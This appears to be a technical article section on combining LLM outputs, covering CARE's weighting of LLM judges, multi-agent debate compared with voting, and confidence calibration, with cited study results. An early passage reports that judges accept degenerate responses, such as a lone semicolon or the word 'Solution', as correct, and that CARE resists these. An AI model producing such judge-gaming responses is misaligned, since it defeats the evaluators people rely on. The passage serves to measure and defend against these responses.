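The Dawid–Skene method did better than a majority vote on three of the six datasets and worse on the other three, falling 15 points below the vote on each of the PKU datasets. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six, but CARE-SVD did worse than the vote on three, so an operator has to choose the version that suits the data.

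CARE also helped with responses designed to exploit a weakness that judges share. When a response contained only a semicolon, a majority vote of the judges accepted it as correct 44.1% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. When the response contained only the word "Solution", CARE-Tensor still accepted it 37.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the majority vote.

CARE's weak point is its assumption that the strongest pattern shared by the judges is quality. If most judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE will treat length as quality and give the most biased judges the most weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the pattern that influences the judges most evenly, but a bias common to all of them would also meet that criterion. They also suggest checking the patterns against a small set of responses rated by people, which requires collecting some labels.

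## When the models read one another's answers

Most of the panels described so far merge answers that the models wrote alone. In a debate, the models read one another's answers first. The usual protocol, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, has four steps:

1. Each model answers the question alone and gives its reasoning.
2. Each model reads the other models' answers and reasoning, then answers again.
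3. The models repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, often one or two.
4. The software takes a plurality vote of the final answers.

Step 2 can spread knowledge or error. A model that knows a fact can pass it to models that don't, and a model with a persuasive mistake can lead the others to give up a right answer. Two counts separate these effects. An answer is corrected if it was wrong before the debate and right afterwards, and abandoned if it was right before and wrong afterwards. The members' average accuracy changes by:

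change = (corrected − abandoned) ÷ (members × questions)

Suppose models A, B and C debate two questions:

| Question | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Côte d'Ivoire | A: Yamoussoukro; B and C: Abidjan | All three: Yamoussoukro |
| Capital of Australia | A and B: Canberra; C: Sydney | All three: Sydney |

B and C each correct a wrong answer on the first question, and A and B each abandon a correct answer on the second, so the total number of correct answers stays the same. The vote is right on one of the two questions both before and after the debate. But the votes were split on both questions before the debate, which showed that both answers were doubtful, and the panel is now unanimous on both.

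A correction must also change the result of the vote to improve the merged answer. If A and B had both correctly answered Yamoussoukro, correcting C would not have changed the merged answer.

A single member's knowledge can spread to the rest of the panel. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had four copies of Qwen2.5-3B debate mathematics problems. When exactly one copy was right at first, the panel's final answer was right 64% of the time. A vote on the first answers could have been right only through a lucky tie-break.

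Results were worse on other tasks. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with Phi-4 on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. When only one of the two was right at first, fewer than half of the debates ended in agreement on the right answer. A model can check the steps of a mathematical solution but not an unfamiliar fact, which may explain the difference. The two studies used different models, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

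### Different models or copies of one

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for mixed debates in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They first tested five debate methods using copies of a single model, and repeated this for four models on nine benchmarks. No method clearly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. They then mixed two models, choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random for each response. The table shows average accuracy over the nine benchmarks for the four methods they tested this way. Society of Minds is the basic protocol described above.

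| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Debates between two different models scored 2 to 6 points above the average of the two single-model debates, and with three of the four methods they also beat the better of the two. Much of the gain came from questions that only one of the models could solve when debating copies of itself.

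However, Zhang, Cui and colleagues compared the mixed debates mainly with averages over the two models. When GPT-4o-mini gave a single answer with step-by-step reasoning, its published scores averaged 77.0%, slightly more than the best mixed debate. This comparison puts the debates at a slight disadvantage, because the Society of Minds prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and adding that request improved the results.

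*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed panels with a stricter baseline, the best panel of copies of a single model. It tested three-member panels of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three debate methods on questions with and without images. The mixed panels beat the best copies in one of the six combinations, tied in one and lost in four. With the basic debate method on text questions, mixed panels and the best copies both scored 72.9%, while the worst copies scored 63.6%.

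The 72.9% baseline may be higher than an operator could reach by choosing a single model. It matches the average of the best score on each of the three text tests, and those scores come from different models. InternLM3-8B, the best single model across all three tests, averaged 72.2% when it debated with copies of itself. Mixing models therefore seems not to have lowered the average score compared with using one model for all three tests.

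Yang, Yi and colleagues found that debates on MATH-500 between Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B usually ended with answers less accurate than Qwen's alone, but more accurate than those of either other model alone. As with voting, a mixed debate compares well with its average member but often poorly with its best.

### Debate or a vote of the same models

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of discussion, because they also change the panel's members. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) kept the members the same in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They formed 80 three-model panels from 19 open models and tested them on arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. In the debates, each model answered once alone and twice more after reading the others' answers. In the control, each model answered three times alone, and a vote decided the combined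 answer. Both methods used nine responses per question.

The debates were right 88.4% of the time and the votes 89.4%. The difference was 0.9 points on a second set of questions. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted the votes by each model's accuracy, voting's lead grew to about 1.4 points.

The debates did worse than voting even though, across the transcripts, models changed 7.6% of answers from wrong to right and only 4.0% from right to wrong. Mixed panels overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for copies of one model. But extra independent answers can also outvote a mistake, without the risk that a model will abandon a right answer after reading a wrong one. In the single-model experiments, debate also took 1.6 times as long as voting and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because each model had to reread the others' responses.

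Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared debate with a vote on the members' first answers. The panel members were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of the 21 combinations of mixed panel and test, even though it used two more rounds of computation than the vote. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for four panels.

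| Panel | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

The panel in the second row loses 7 to 8 points even though it has two copies of the stronger model and only one of the weaker. The weaker model is only part of the cause, since three copies of Llama lost 3 to 4 points by debating one another.

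When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to social pressure, but a question that only one model answers correctly may also be harder, and that model may be less sure of its answer. Telling the models that they would be scored only on correctness did not help. Elahi and colleagues' gating rule, which keeps a model's first answer unless its confidence rises enough, is a more direct safeguard.

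### Why the studies disagree

The members' strength explains part of the difference. When Ferreira and colleagues sorted their panels by ability, debates among three strong models beat the vote by 0.4 points, while debates among one middling and two weak models lost to it by 2.9 points. Stronger models are probably better at recognising a bad argument. Mistral-7B, which answered only 34% of the MMLU questions correctly, may have been unable to judge the other models' reasoning.

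Whether debate helps also depends on the task. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, it helped four of the seven mixed panels on GSM8K and none on CommonsenseQA. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "disintegrating", "wearing out" and "falling apart". A model can make a reasonable case for several of these, so a good argument is weak evidence that an answer is the one marked correct. Errors are easier to find in solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

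The computing budget can reverse the result. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten mixed panels:

| Exchanges after the first answers | Responses per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (a vote of the first answers) | 3 | 84.6% |
| One | 6 | 87.2% |
| Two | 9 | 87.4% |
| Three | 12 | 87.5% |
| Four | 15 | 87.0% |

Debate appears to score almost 3 points higher than a vote of three answers, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first exchange. That advantage disappears when the vote uses nine answers, as the debate does. A study that compares a debate with the members' first answers therefore measures the effect of extra responses as well as discussion.

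Debate used more computing than the vote in Wynn and colleagues' study, so the budget cannot explain why debate did so badly there. Prompts and scoring may explain some of it. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.8 points on MMLU by debating in that study, but in *M3MAD-Bench* they scored 74.6% after debating, compared with 71.8% for one answer from the same model. The model's solo accuracy on MMLU also differed by 16 points between the studies, so they cannot have measured it in the same way.

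Ferreira and colleagues describe two measurement errors that particularly affect debates. A long debate can exceed the amount of text a model is set up to process. The model then returns nothing, and the software counts this as a wrong answer. When the researchers fixed this in their single-model experiments, debate trailed voting by 0.1 points instead of 1.8. Models also tend to quote one another before giving their own conclusions, so software that records the first answer in a response may record one that the model goes on to reject.

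Nearly all the models in these studies are small or date from 2024. Stronger models might resist bad arguments better, but they also make fewer errors for a debate to correct.

### Showing the models one another's confidence

In a basic debate, a guess can look as authoritative as a well-founded answer. Lin and Hooi therefore built ConfMAD, a debate system that attaches a confidence score to each answer. Two models first answer alone, then take turns debating for two rounds. Their prompt includes instructions to pay special attention to the scores and examine low-confidence answers more closely. If the models still disagree after that, the system returns the answer with the higher score.

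ReConcile converts every model's confidence with the same fixed lookup table, whereas ConfMAD can recalibrate each model's scores before the other model sees them, using functions fitted on separate questions. The table shows the results of debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU questions, using token scores. The last two columns cover questions on which only one model was right and the two models' scores differed.

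| Scores shown | Accuracy | Right model more confident, before the debate | Right model more confident, after one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | – | – |
| Raw | 80.1% | 60.8% | 27.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 83.3% | 68.3% | 58.5% |
| Platt scaling | 83.5% | 66.8% | 57.5% |

Showing raw scores was no better than showing none. After one exchange, the wrong model had the higher raw score in almost three-quarters of the remaining disagreements, so the scores favoured the wrong answer in both the second exchange and the final choice. Recalibration raised accuracy by more than 3 points. It probably also broke many ties between the two models' raw scores, since the comparison before the debate covers 394 questions with Platt scaling but only 212 with raw scores.

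Unmatched scales did not always do this much damage. Across two pairs of models and four tests, Platt scaling of the token scores raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points over raw scores, but lowered it slightly in two of the eight cases.

The recalibrated scores seem to have affected the discussion as well as the final choice. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's own last answers were right 80.6% of the time without confidence scores and 83.3% with Platt-scaled scores, and Phi-4's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.7%. Lin and Hooi did not compare the debates with a vote of equally many independent answers, so it is unclear whether ConfMAD would do better than such a vote, which Ferreira and colleagues' debates did not.

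Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), in *DebUnc*, tried two ways of conveying confidence. The first puts a number from 1 to 10 next to each answer in the prompt. The second changes the reading model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. It multiplies the attention given to an answer by the inverse of the uncertainty of the model that wrote it, so confident answers have more influence. The second method requires access to the reading model's internal workings, which rules out most commercial models.

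Three copies of Mistral-7B debated questions from several benchmarks. The table shows their average accuracy with real and simulated confidence scores. The real scores were based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The simulated scores were always high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

| How the models received confidence | Real scores | Perfect scores |
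|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 53% | 53% |
| As a number in the prompt | 54% | 57% |
| Through attention | 55% | 67% |

Better scores would help much more than the real ones did, but only if the models used them. With a perfect score next to every answer, the panel gained only 4 points, which suggests that this model often ignored the scores or could not apply them.

Yoffe and colleagues tested only panels made of copies of one model, which share a confidence scale. In a mixed panel, the attention method could permanently favor the model that reports lower uncertainty. If model A's uncertainty is typically 0.2 and model B's is 0.4, A's answers would get twice the multiplier of B's, even if both models were equally accurate. ConfMAD's results with raw scores suggest that the scores would need to be recalibrated before the method is used on a mixed panel.

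### Calibration through discussion

A discussion might also improve the scores themselves, since a model that reads a strong objection has a reason to lower its confidence. Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*, made an early attempt at this, called Collaborative Calibration:

1. Six members based on Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and a model from the company Cohere answer the question with different prompting methods and give their confidence.
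2. The software groups answers that mean the same thing and assigns them to six copies of GPT-3.5, in proportion to the votes.
3. Each copy argues for its assigned answer, and the others rate the argument. A search tool checks some of the factual claims.
4. Each copy reads one argument for its answer and one against, then votes again and revises its confidence.
5. The system returns the majority answer and an average of the revised scores.

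On four of six tests, the method had a lower expected calibration error than earlier methods that need no training. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, its error was 0.026, compared with 0.052 for a method that combined stated confidence with agreement among six samples. But the simpler method had a better Brier score on AmbigQA (0.098 against 0.126) and on three other tests. The discussion therefore often brought average confidence closer to accuracy without making the individual probabilities more accurate.

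On TriviaQA, both measures improved between the first stage and the end of the discussion, so the second stage helped there. But that stage also included fact-checking and used only GPT-3.5, so the improvement is not clear evidence that discussion between different models helps.

Later results are less encouraging. In ConfMAD, the correct model was less often the more confident one after an exchange than before, even with recalibrated scores. Some of this decline is expected because the models settle the easier disagreements first. Lin and Hooi also fitted their recalibration functions only on answers given before discussion, so the functions may not suit confidence revised after reading another model's answer. In Elahi and colleagues' tests, discussion also barely improved how well the merged score identified correct answers. Recalibration has better support than discussion as a way to make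 confidence scores reliable.

### Why agreement after a debate is weaker evidence

Suppose three models answer a two-option question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. They all agree on 37% of questions, and these unanimous answers are right 93% of the time. Now suppose the models debate and the minority always joins the majority. The merged answers don't change, so the panel is still right 78% of the time. But every answer is now unanimous, so unanimous answers are right only 78% of the time, down from 93%.

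Each member's accuracy has risen from 70% to 78%, but all three are now right or wrong together. The panel therefore no longer has the disagreement that showed which answers to check, and by the formula for effective votes its three members count as one vote.

Real debates are less extreme but move in this direction. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why accuracy often peaks after a round or two. As the models read increasingly similar material, their answers become more correlated, and the vote has less independent evidence to combine.

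Their analysis builds on a 2025 result by Choi and colleagues, who modelled a debater as counting each answer it reads as further evidence. Suppose model A would give the right answer 80% of the time and model B 60%, and each model's own view counts as much as ten answers from others. After each reads one answer from the other, their chances of being right are:

- A: (8 + 0.6) ÷ 11 = 78.2%
- B: (6 + 0.8) ÷ 11 = 61.8%

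A gets worse, B gets better, and the average stays at 70%. This fits the finding that mixed debates on MATH-500 ended with an accuracy between those of their strongest and weakest members. Choi and colleagues proved that with copies of one model, which start from the same accuracy, the expected accuracy of each stays the same.

The models can raise the average only if they judge the arguments as well as count the answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues add this ability to the calculation and show that its benefit shrinks with each round, because the evidence a model has accumulated makes its view harder to change. They also trained models to choose between conflicting solutions, which improved debates between copies of one model.

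The models do not always judge one another's answers well. Li, Duan and colleagues examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 of them to models reinforcing one another's false assumptions. In another 17, the right answer appeared during the debate, but the final merging step did not select it.

An operator can limit the loss by saving the models' answers from before the debate. If those answers already agreed, the agreement is evidence from separate attempts, although it may still come from errors learned in training. If the models agreed only after reading one another's answers, the operator can use the saved answers to see how much of the final agreement came from the discussion.
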